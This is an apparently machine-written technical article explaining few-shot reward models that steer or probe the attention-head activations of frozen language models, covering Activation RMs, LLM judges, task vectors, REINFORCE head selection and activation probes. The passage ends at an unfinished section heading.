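# Few-shot reward models built by steering the activations of a frozen language model

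## Reward models, and what a frozen model can offer in their place

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how well the answer matches human preference. Developers use reward models because nobody has found a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Reward models are usually language models retrained on a large collection of such choices. A newer family of methods keeps the language model "frozen", meaning its weights don't change, and uses between about a dozen and a few hundred labelled examples to alter, or only read, the vectors the network computes as it processes text. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai et al., 2025) proposed the main example, the Activation Reward Model (Activation RM), which replaces the outputs of certain components of the network with averages from the labelled examples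 and then uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

### The usual reward model

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human choices between answers and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, this last step usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Without a constraint of this kind, training tends to produce answers that score highly but are not good. Developers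 can also use the score without further training, through best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a scalar head, a small layer of weights that turns the network's last internal vector into one number. The training data are trios: a prompt, the answer people chose and the answer they rejected. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for the odds in a contest between two items of unequal strength. If the chosen answer has score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, the formula puts the probability of the human choice at

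$$P = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts the weights to make the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

as small as possible on average over the trios.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives the human choice a probability of P = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − P, which is 0.27 for the correct ranking and 0.73 for the swapped one. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore affect the weights most, while a pair with a gap of 3 (P ≈ 0.95) has little effect. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap and the loss unchanged, so a Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to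 the same prompt.

Training a reward model this way takes many labels. The scalar head needs one weight for each entry in the internal vector it receives, which typically has thousands, and the model underneath has billions more weights. A hundred comparisons are too few to determine that many weights. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and one pass through a hundred comparisons is very little training. Chai and colleagues start from the problem that every new criterion, such as resistance to a newly discovered bias, requires new data and another round of training.

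### Judging without retraining

A developer can ask a language model that already follows instructions to judge which of two answers is better. In this set-up, known as an LLM judge, the prompt contains the user's request, both answers and instructions for comparing them, and the model writes a verdict. The prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants, is typical. The model must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, avoid favouring an answer for its position or length, and give a short explanation followed by "A", "B", or "C" for a tie.

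The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was more polished. GPT-4 picked the right answer 73.1% of the time with a plain prompt, and 80.8% with a few general rules added, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first. That gain required no labels, so a method that uses a hundred labels should be compared with a well-worded prompt rather than a plain one.

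Many LLM judges reverse their verdict when the two answers swap places, and a warning in the prompt does not reliably remove this effect of position. The common remedy is order averaging, which means running the judge on both orders and averaging the two results. Suppose the judge's log-odds in favour of answer X are *d* + *b* when X comes first and *d* − *b* when X comes second, where *d* reflects the answers themselves and *b* is a bonus for first place. With *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the probability of a verdict for X is 0.82 in one order and 0.38 in the other, so a single run would favour whichever answer came first. The average is 0.60, which favours X. Under these assumptions, the average is above one half exactly when *d* is positive, however large *b* is. Order averaging requires two runs per verdict instead of one, and it does not correct for surface cues such as length or tone, because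 these are the same in both orders.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its reasoning for each order of the two answers, then reconcile the verdicts if they differed, a method related to order averaging but not identical to it. Compared with a single round of written reasoning, this raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 88.3% to 96.2%, and accuracy from 80.2% to 83.0%. But GPT-4 had an accuracy of 83.7% when it used the same rules without written reasoning and judged each order only once.

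A developer can supply labels by placing solved examples, each with its correct verdict, in the prompt before the pair to be judged. Researchers call this in-context learning, and "8-shot" means eight examples. It is easy to try, but results are inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues found that adding examples made no significant difference, though they used 2023 models. Eight paired examples put sixteen answers before the two being judged, and the model has to process them all again for each new verdict unless the system stores the intermediate results.

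Token-probability scoring drops the written verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The developer shows the model one answer, asks whether it meets the criterion, and records the probability of "Yes":

$$s(\text{answer}) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{prompt, answer, question}).$$

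The model might write "Yes" for two answers but assign "Yes" a probability of 0.81 for one and 0.64 for the other, and these probabilities rank the answers. Since the model sees one answer at a time, the order of the answers can't affect the scores, which can rank ten answers as easily as two. However, ordinary training doesn't tie this probability to the share of people who would approve, so the scores may bunch near 0 or 1, or change with the phrasing of the question. In a paired version, the model sees both answers and the developer compares the probabilities of "A" and "B", which brings back the position effect. Chai and colleagues describe their token-probability baseline in terms of "Yes", but the prompt templates in their appendix contain two answers and an instruction to reply "A" or "B".

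### Activations, heads and the residual stream

Steering and probing both require access to the network's internal activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. At each token position, the model carries a long vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output back, so the stream is a running sum of the initial representation and the layers' outputs. The term "activations" covers these vectors and all the other intermediate vectors the network computes from an input, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed.

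Only one kind of component moves information between positions: the attention head. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and a model with seven billion parameters typically has several hundred in all. A head at a given position gathers information from earlier positions and outputs a fairly short vector *z*. A matrix of weights then projects that vector up to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it in:

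$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_m W_m z_m,$$

where *m* runs over the heads of the layer. (Each layer also has a second part, which works on every position separately and adds its own result.) Chai and colleagues intervene on *z*, the output of a single head before the projection. Other methods add a vector to *x* directly.

The last position of the prompt matters most, because the network computes its verdict there. By that point the heads have had the chance to bring in whatever they gather from the request, the answers and the question. After the final layer, the model compares the finished vector *h* with a stored vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary, and the comparison gives the token's probability. The log of the ratio between "Yes" and "No" is then

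$$\log\frac{P(\text{"Yes"})}{P(\text{"No"})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h,$$

apart from a constant in some models. A scalar head computes *w* · *h* with a *w* that it has learnt from preference data. Token-probability scoring and the standard reward model are thus closer relatives than they look: both read one direction of the same final vector. The difference is that preference training chose the direction in one case and reshaped the layers beneath it, while in the other the direction is whatever ordinary language training left there. If a frozen model computes a good judgement somewhere inside but the "Yes" direction captures it badly, a few labels might be enough to repair the reading. If the judgement is nowhere in the activations, no amount of steering or reading will supply it.

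### Four uses for the same labels

Someone with *n* labelled examples and an ordinary language model can use the examples in four ways, which differ in what they change and how much access to the model they require.

| Use of the labels | What changes | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Put them in the prompt | Only the input text | Text in, text out; token probabilities if the score is to be a number |
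| Steer with them | Activations, during each run | Reading and overwriting activations |
| Fit a probe, a small classifier on activations | Nothing in the model; the classifier is separate | Reading activations |
| Fine-tune on them | The weights, or a small set of added weights | The weights, and enough memory to train |

The differences in the access column matter a lot in practice. Prompting works with any commercial model behind an interface, but the other uses generally do not. Chai and colleagues list as a limitation that their method cannot run on closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, so customers can fine-tune a model without having the weights, but no comparable service for overwriting activations is in common use.

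Steering and probing also have an advantage over prompting. Once the developer has extracted the averages or fitted the classifier, the examples no longer have to accompany each new question, so *n* can grow past what a prompt comfortably holds. Fine-tuning has the same advantage. Chai and colleagues compare their method with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common form of fine-tuning that needs the fewest computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them.

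Their experiments compared all four uses on the same models, but with unequal label budgets. For reading, they used sparse attention vectors, a method that picks out informative attention heads and classifies new inputs by those heads' outputs. The prompted judge received eight examples, while steering had up to 130 and LoRA had 130, so part of any gap between the prompted judge and the steered model may come from the extra labels rather than from steering. The budget of 130 applies to one criterion at a time. Chai and colleagues set aside the first 130 examples of each section of a benchmark, so the pool for RewardBench's four sections held 520 labels, which is still tiny by the standards of reward modelling.

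### What the tests measure

Most evidence on reward models is accuracy on pairs of answers. A benchmark supplies prompts with a better and a worse answer, the model scores both, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. For a judge that writes verdicts, accuracy is the share of verdicts that name the better answer. A model that guesses gets about 50%, and so does a judge that always names the first answer, provided the benchmark shuffles the order. Accuracy well below 50% means that something about the worse answers reliably leads the model to score them higher.

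Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the gap between two scores, so 0.51 against 0.49 counts the same as 0.99 against 0.01. It is also noisy on small sets. With 100 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of five percentage points, so 57% is weak evidence of skill.

The source of the labels limits what a high score can mean. Annotators often disagree about everyday answers; Zeng and colleagues cite agreement of 66% in one preference collection and 63% in another. The main benchmarks therefore tend to use pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason.

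*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 such pairs in four sections: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In the reasoning section, the rejected answer may be the same program as the chosen answer, but with a bug in it. This section holds nearly half of the pairs, so averaging over pairs gives code and mathematics much more weight than averaging over sections does.

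*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of the domains, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, so chance is 25%. The sixth has several valid answers per question. At publication, a trained reward model with eight billion parameters led the table at 84.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge at 79.5, so preference training still provided something that prompting a much more capable general model did not.

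*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that also accept images. It has 5,211 pairs of answers covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions. Hired experts labelled the long answers, and most of the other labels came from existing answer keys. The answers in each pair are in random order. The best judges of early 2025 scored 72%, where chance is 50%.

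Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar for the GPT-4 experiments above. It has 419 pairs of answers, each with one that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. For 319 of the pairs, they looked for a wrong answer with an engaging tone or a tidy format. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs, but judges built on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the 319. RewardBench includes all 419 pairs, which make up over nine tenths of its harder chat section, so results on that section and on LLMBar measure nearly the same thing.

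## How labelled examples become a steered reward model

An Activation RM overwrites the outputs of selected attention heads with their averages over the labelled examples. Evidence that an average of internal vectors can substitute for a set of examples came from research on in-context learning, two years before anyone applied the idea to reward models.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied how models use the solved examples in a prompt. They gave models a few input-output pairs, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a dummy query, and copied the residual stream at the last position after a middle layer. They then ran the model on a real query without examples and replaced the residual stream at the same position and layer with the copy, which they called a task vector. Over 18 simple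 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, accuracy was 10–20%. When the prompt contained examples of one task and the vector came from another, the models mostly performed the vector's task (77–95% accuracy in three pairings).

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for one task. Then, on prompts whose labels were shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect and summed their averages to get a function vector. Adding such vectors to the residual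 stream on prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) later applied the same method of ranking heads to models that take images as input.

Testing heads one at a time misses heads that matter only in combination. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, where they looked for task vectors in an image model with 512 heads. Trying every subset would take 2^512 tests, so they searched with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also overwrote the head outputs with the averages instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

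The Activation RM builds directly on the method that Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*. They averaged head outputs over many separate prompts, each with a few solved examples, so they could use more examples than fit in one prompt. Earlier work had used the same data to compute the averages and to choose the heads. Huang, Mitra and colleagues instead chose the heads using a second labelled set, written in the format of the questions the model would later face. Most of their tests used images, but they also tested a text-only model, LLaMA-3-8B, on translating English into Spanish. It scored 65.2% with ten examples in the prompt, 68.5% with 400, and 76.7% with task vectors built from 100 prompts of four examples each. To build the Activation RM, Chai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers,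 kept this method but asked the model about the quality of an answer.

### Templates and averages

Chai and colleagues put every labelled example into a fixed template. The pairwise template contains the user's prompt, Response A, Response B and the question "Which response better meets the [specified criteria]?" The single-answer template contains one response and a question about whether it meets the criteria. The developer fills in the bracketed criteria, so they are given in words as well as through the labels.

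The model then processes each of the *n* filled-in templates, and the developer records the output $z_m$ of every head *m* at the last token of the input. The mean activation of a head is

$$\mu_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_m(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the *i*-th input. This step needs one forward pass per input, and at the end the developer has one short vector for each head.

It is not entirely clear how the labels enter this average. In the formula in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, each recorded output depends on the prompt, the response and the label. But in these models information travels only forward through the text, and the last token of the input comes before the verdict. A label can therefore affect the recorded output only if it appears earlier in the prompt, as part of a solved example. Huang and colleagues build their prompts this way, and Chai and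 colleagues probably do too. Chai and colleagues' code can place solved examples before the query, and one of their ablations varies the number of examples "per entry" between 2 and 12. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, one of their two main models, the main RewardBench results are identical to the results for two examples per entry. If the prompts held no solved examples, the averages would only record how the model responds to this kind of question, and the labels would affect only the choice of heads.

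*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, a mean activation averages vectors that are already combinations of examples. That may be harmless for a criterion that looks much the same in every example, but it could lose a lot of information about a criterion like "correct mathematics". Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where and What Matters* that averaging many examples into one fixed multimodal task vector discards details of the task.

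In the pairwise template, the average can also pick up a preference for one letter. Suppose a head outputs *c* + *d* when A is the better response and *c* − *d* when B is. Its average over $n_A$ examples of one kind and $n_B$ of the other is

$$\mu = c + \frac{n_A - n_B}{n}\,d.$$

With equal numbers, only the common part *c* remains. Chai and colleagues randomise the order of the responses, so the fraction multiplying *d* is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size for $n$ examples, or 0.09 for 130 and 0.29 for 12. With a dozen labels, entering every pair in both orders would be safer.

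### Choosing the heads

Overwriting every head would erase nearly everything the model has gathered about the answer it is judging, so the developer has to pick a subset. For this the method gives each head a number $\theta_m$ and a probability of replacement

$$p_m = \sigma(\theta_m).$$

At each step, the algorithm draws several random masks. A mask has a Bernoulli variable $\alpha_m$ for each head, equal to 1 with probability $p_m$ (overwrite this head) and 0 otherwise (leave it alone). For each mask, the model judges a labelled example with the selected heads overwritten, and the reward *R* is the log-probability of the correct verdict. The aim is to find values of θ that maximize the expected reward.

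There is no ordinary gradient to follow here, because a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. REINFORCE gets around this with the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\alpha)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\alpha)\big].$$

For Bernoulli variables, the derivative of $\log p_\theta(\alpha)$ with respect to $\theta_m$ is simply $\alpha_m - p_m$. With *K* masks per step, the update in its plainest form is

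$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta_m + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k - b)(\alpha_{k,m} - p_m),$$

where η is the step size and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. If the masks that overwrite a head do better than the others, its probability of replacement goes up. The baseline makes no difference to the expected update, since $\alpha_m - p_m$ is zero on average, but it reduces the noise. Hojel and colleagues write the update without one.

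The search settings vary between the methods. Hojel and colleagues start every θ at −1, so the search begins by overwriting about 27% of positions. They draw 32 masks for each of 10 images, take 600 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and check the current θ on held-out data every 50 steps to keep the best version. Huang and colleagues start from random values and draw 32 masks per labelled example. At the end, they draw one last mask from the learnt probabilities and use it from then on. Unless those probabilities have moved close to 0 or 1, a second draw would give a different set of heads. Chai and colleagues, like Hojel and colleagues, take 600 steps. If they also drew 32 masks per example and used one example per step, their search took 19,200 forward passes, far more than the averaging needs.

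The search adjusts several hundred parameters over 600 steps to raise a reward computed from labels, which most people in machine learning would call training. Chai and colleagues describe their method as needing "no additional training", which is right in the sense that the language model's weights never change and no gradient passes through it. The search can still overfit, since 130 labels aren't many for choosing among hundreds of heads. The labels it uses also count toward the label budget. Chai and colleagues call them "validation examples", and they presumably come from the same 130.

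The head search also counts as a use of the data when privacy matters. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) built a version of multimodal task vectors that limits what an outsider can infer about any one example. They add noise to the averages, but if the head search runs on private examples, they must also add noise to the choice of mask, which uses up some of the privacy budget. When similar public data exist, they run the search on those instead.

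Ma and colleagues report two weaknesses in the search. Repeated runs of multimodal task vectors chose inconsistent sets of heads, and some of the chosen heads had little or no effect on the model's predictions. Their alternative measures how sensitive each head is to examples. They run the same query with and without solved examples in the prompt, take the distance between the head's two outputs, and average over many queries:

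$$\bar\Delta_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\| z_m(\text{examples}_t, \text{query}_t) - z_m(\text{query}_t)\big\|.$$

Ma and colleagues keep the 64 heads with the largest values. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, this cut the search from 6,000 seconds to 88 with the Qwen-VL-7B model. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 58.3%, but the choice of heads may not be the only reason, because they also dropped the single average. They sort each head's recorded outputs into 16 clusters and use REINFORCE to pick which cluster centre to insert, so the method still uses reinforcement learning on labelled data. All five of their benchmarks involve answering questions about images or classifying them, rather than judging answers, so it's uncertain whether the gain would carry over to reward models.

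### Reading the score

With the averages μ and the chosen set of heads λ, the score of a response *r* to a prompt *p* is

$$s(r \mid p) = P\big(\text{"Yes"} \mid p, r, \text{question};\; z_m := \mu_m \text{ for } m \in \lambda\big).$$

All later layers work with the altered residual stream, while heads outside λ continue to compute their outputs from the new prompt and answer.

This formula scores one response at a time, but the benchmark prompts contain two, and the model must answer "A" or "B". In the RewardBench prompt, the responses are called Answer 1 and Answer 2, and "A" means Answer 1 is better. The published accuracies therefore probably describe a steered pairwise judge, for which the developer compares the probabilities of the two letters. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning need the single-answer score, which can behave quite differently from the pairwise judge under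 steering.

### A toy example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model has four heads, each of which outputs one number instead of a vector, and the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are the sum of the four outputs. The developer has labelled two good answers and two bad ones, and the bad ones happen to be long. Head 1 responds to quality and head 2 to length, while head 3's output is constant and head 4's is noise. For simplicity, the prompts contain no solved examples, so the labels affect the model's output only through the choice of heads.

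| Answer | Correct verdict | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Log-odds of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | No | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | No | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Mean activation | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |

Without steering, the bad answers get higher log-odds on average than the good ones, because head 2 outweighs head 1.

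Every θ starts at 0, so each head has an even chance of replacement. Suppose the algorithm draws two masks. One overwrites heads 2 and 4, which gives log-odds of 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the four answers and an average log-probability of −0.41 for the correct verdict. The other overwrites heads 1 and 4. The log-odds are now −0.5, −0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and the reward is −1.78. The average reward is −1.09, so the better mask lies 0.68 above it and the worse mask 0.68 below. With a step size of 1, the update for head 2 is

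$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.68 \times (1-0.5) + (-0.68)\times(0-0.5)\big] = 0.34.$$

The same calculation gives −0.34 for head 1 and 0 for heads 3 and 4, because each of those two had the same setting in both masks. The probability of replacement is now 0.58 for head 2 and 0.42 for head 1. Real searches repeat this hundreds of times with many more masks.

Suppose the search selects only head 2 to overwrite, and steering replaces its output with 0.5. A new answer that is long and poor has head outputs of −0.6, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. Steering lowers its log-odds from 2.0 to 0.5, which gives a score of σ(0.5) = 0.62. For a short, good answer with outputs of 0.9, −1, 0.5 and 0.1, steering raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 2.0 and the score from 0.62 to 0.88, so the good answer now correctly ranks above the poor one.

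### Replacing an output or adding a difference

Many steering methods add a vector to an activation and leave the original value in place. *REAL* (2025) sets out the usual recipe at the level of heads: choose the heads, derive a steering vector for each, and add a multiple of that vector to the head's output while the model runs. With preference labels, a natural choice of vector is the average output for preferred answers minus the average for rejected ones,

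$$v_m = \mu_m^{\text{preferred}} - \mu_m^{\text{rejected}}, \qquad z_m \leftarrow z_m + \varepsilon v_m,$$

where ε sets the strength. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups of answers have in common, such as the template and the general topic, and leaves the direction in which they differ. A mean activation retains the common part. Another contrast is that addition preserves everything the head computed about the new answer, while replacement wipes it out.

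In the toy model, the preferred-minus-rejected difference in activation is 2 for head 1, −3 for head 2, and 0 for the other two. Together these differences form a vector that points from bad answers towards good ones, but adding it at full strength lowers the log-odds of every answer by 1. The long, poor answer falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and the short, good one from 0.5 to −0.5, so the poor answer still scores higher.

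### What a constant can change

The same thing happens in any model where the score is a linear function of the vector being steered. Let *h*(*r*) be that vector for response *r*, and let *w* be the direction that gives the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". If steering adds a fixed vector *v*, then

$$w\cdot(h(r)+v) = w\cdot h(r) + w\cdot v.$$

The last term doesn't depend on *r*, so it shifts all single-answer scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It therefore can't improve accuracy on pairs or change which of N answers comes first. This holds exactly for log-odds, and for the probability of "Yes" as long as "Yes" and "No" together take nearly all the probability. The shift can still change how many answers clear a fixed threshold such as 0.5, which matters if the developer wants to accept or reject answers one by one.

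In a pairwise prompt, a constant shift can raise accuracy because *w* now gives the log-odds of "A" over "B", so the shift favours one letter over the other. In the earlier order-averaging example, the judge gave the better answer a probability of 0.82 in first place and 0.38 in second, because first place added 1 to the log-odds. A steering vector with *w* · *v* = −1 cancels this bonus, and the probability becomes 0.62 in both orders. The judge becomes more accurate without getting better at telling good answers from bad. Order averaging corrects the same bias, so a fair test of pairwise steering should also apply it to the unsteered judge. If the advantage of steering then disappears, it came mostly from correcting for position.

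Replacement is more than a constant shift even in a linear model. If a head with projection $W_m$ gets the fixed output $\mu_m$, the log-odds change by

$$w\cdot W_m\mu_m - w\cdot W_m z_m(r).$$

The first term is the same for every response, so it can't affect single-answer rankings. The second removes the head's contribution to the judgement of this particular response. In the toy model, the entire benefit came from this removal, since overwriting head 2 with 0 or 100 would have ranked the two new answers in the same order as overwriting it with the mean activation. So if the read-out were linear, the labels would improve rankings only by identifying which heads to overwrite, and the averages would make no difference. The abstract of the July 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* calls the steering part of the method "activation denoising", which is consistent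 with this.

Real models have nonlinear layers after most of the replaced heads, so adding a constant can do more. For example, a later unit might output 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then output the excess. If two answers give it inputs of 0.2 and 0.8, it outputs 0 for both. If steering adds 1 to each input, the outputs become 0.2 and 0.8, and a difference that was already in the activations but had no effect now affects the verdict. A shift in the residual stream can also change which earlier tokens the later heads read from. Todd and colleagues have evidence that function vectors work like this. Adding one in the early or middle layers made the model perform the task, but the effect fell off sharply in late layers. If the vector simply pushed the final read-out towards certain words, adding it late should work about as well as adding it early. However, they tested tasks such as antonyms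 and capitals, and judging an answer against a criterion may work differently.

In results from Huang and colleagues, the contents of the average seem to matter less than the method suggests. With the model ViLA-1.5-8B on VizWiz, putting four examples in the prompt gave 39.3% accuracy. Using the mean activation from a single four-example prompt gave 57.4%, which also beat averaging over 100 such prompts. The comparison with prompting isn't quite fair, since the head search needs labelled examples of its own. But if the examples worked mainly through the information in the average, 400 of them should beat four. Much of the gain may come from the choice of heads, or a rough signal may be enough to trigger the right later computation. A developer could separate these possibilities by overwriting the chosen heads with zeros, or with averages from prompts with random labels, and checking how much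 accuracy remains.

### Access and computing needs

To build an Activation RM, a developer has to read the output of every attention head during a forward pass and overwrite some of those outputs before the layer projects them. This is easy with open weights and a library such as PyTorch, which Chai and colleagues used, because the developer can attach a few lines of code to each layer. The method can't run on a closed model, even if the provider returns complete token probabilities, because customers can't insert anything into the computation.

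The hardware demands are modest. Chai and colleagues ran all their experiments on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and Huang and colleagues used a single, smaller A6000. REINFORCE needs only forward passes, so the developer doesn't have to store the intermediate results that fine-tuning keeps to compute gradients. Ma and colleagues measured 19.8 GB of memory use for the multimodal task vector method on a model with seven billion parameters. In their test, the head search took 100 minutes and answering a question took about half a second.

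The finished reward model needs little storage beyond the frozen language model. For a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the mean activations of all the heads come to 131,072 numbers, or about a quarter of a megabyte at 16 bits each. A developer could keep hundreds of criteria on disk and load one language model for all of them. Each new criterion requires its own averages and, in principle, its own head search. Huang and colleagues found that heads chosen on a flower-classification task also worked for classifying birds, once they had recomputed the averages. If heads chosen for one preference criterion also worked for others, adding a criterion would take only a few dozen forward passes.

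## Reading the preference from activations instead of steering them

Instead of steering a model's activations, a developer can record them and use the same labels to train a probe that predicts the preference directly. The developer runs the language model as usual and ignores the verdict it would have given. Adding a constant vector to *h* can't change how a linear read-out *w* · *h* ranks single answers, whereas a linear probe can, because it replaces *w*. In effect, the probe is the scalar head of an ordinary reward model on top of frozen layers.

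Like a scalar head, a linear classifier on activations has far more weights than there are labels, so it can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Designs differ mainly in how they address this problem.

### Sparse attention vectors

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, proposed sparse attention vectors, which need no fitted weights at all. They record every head's output at the last token, as in an Activation RM, but average the outputs separately for each label *c*:

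$$\mu_m^c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_m(x_i).$$

Each head then classifies inputs on its own, choosing the label whose mean has the highest cosine similarity to the head's output. The developer counts how many labelled examples each head gets right and keeps the best 20 heads. These heads classify new inputs by majority vote.

Sparse attention vectors made large gains on some tasks with only about 20 examples per label. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B, they raised accuracy at spotting hallucinations in answers about images from 34.7% with a plain prompt to 80.8%. Multimodal task vectors, the steering method behind the Activation RM, reached only 37.3%. On BLINK, a set of visual puzzles, the plain prompt scored 45.0%, task vectors 44.5% and sparse attention vectors 51.8%. An accuracy of 34.7% on a question with two possible answers is worse than guessing, so much of the largest gain may come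 from correcting a bias toward one answer. All the tasks were classification problems with images, and none involved predicting which of two answers people prefer.

Some heads may be chosen only because they classify the labelled examples well by chance. If 800 heads carry no information about the label and there are 40 labelled examples, about seven heads will classify at least 70% of the examples correctly by chance. The real number would be higher, because each example is included in the mean for its own label. Voting reduces the effect of these heads but does not remove it. Twenty votes also give only 21 possible scores, which is coarse for ranking many answers to one prompt.

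Reading activations can also pick up an irrelevant feature from the labelled examples. In the toy example with four heads, head 1 (quality) and head 2 (length) each separate the good answers from the bad ones perfectly, so this method would keep both. The new classifier would then count length against an answer, which works when the bad answers are the long ones. But a good answer that is long would get one vote for it from head 1 and one against it from head 2.

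### Probes on the residual stream

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, fit a logistic regression to pairs of nearly identical prompts. Each prompt contains both answers and ends with a sentence that names the better one, as Choice 1 in one version and Choice 2 in the other. The vectors at the last token, $h^+$ and $h^-$, share most of their content, and subtraction cancels it. One thing that remains is the difference between the tokens "1" and "2", which is the same for every pair. Subtracting each group's average, $\mu^+$ or $\mu^-$, removes this as well, and the probe is

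$$P(\text{Choice 1}) = \sigma\big(w\cdot[(h^+-\mu^+)-(h^--\mu^-)]\big).$$

The unsupervised version finds *w* without labels. It takes the first principal component, the direction along which the centred differences vary most. This assumes that the model's own judgement is the largest remaining source of variation. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so choosing which end means "better" requires other information, such as a single labelled pair.

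Maiya and colleagues compared these probes with the models' verdicts on six datasets, three with human ratings of summaries or stories and three on common-sense reasoning. They tested 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The unsupervised probes agreed with the labels better than the verdicts did in every case except the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Position bias can't explain this gap, because the verdicts were averaged over both orders of each pair. A probe on a small model also nearly always beat prompting on much larger models of the same family. Both methods need two forward passes per pair. Supervised probes did better still, but they used 5,000 labels, so the unsupervised result is more relevant to someone with a hundred.

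Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, use much smaller probes. They run the judge on both orders of a pair and record the residual stream at the position where the verdict comes. At each layer, they apply the model's final read-out as if that layer were the last one, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a provisional verdict $v_\ell$ for each layer ℓ, which they average over the two orders. The probe is then a weighted sum of these verdicts,

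$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_\ell w_\ell v_\ell\Big).$$

The probe has 41 parameters for a model with 40 layers. A second version compresses the residual stream itself to 48 principal components and has 49 parameters. Probes of this size are suitable when only a few hundred labels are available.

### SparseRM and INSPECTOR

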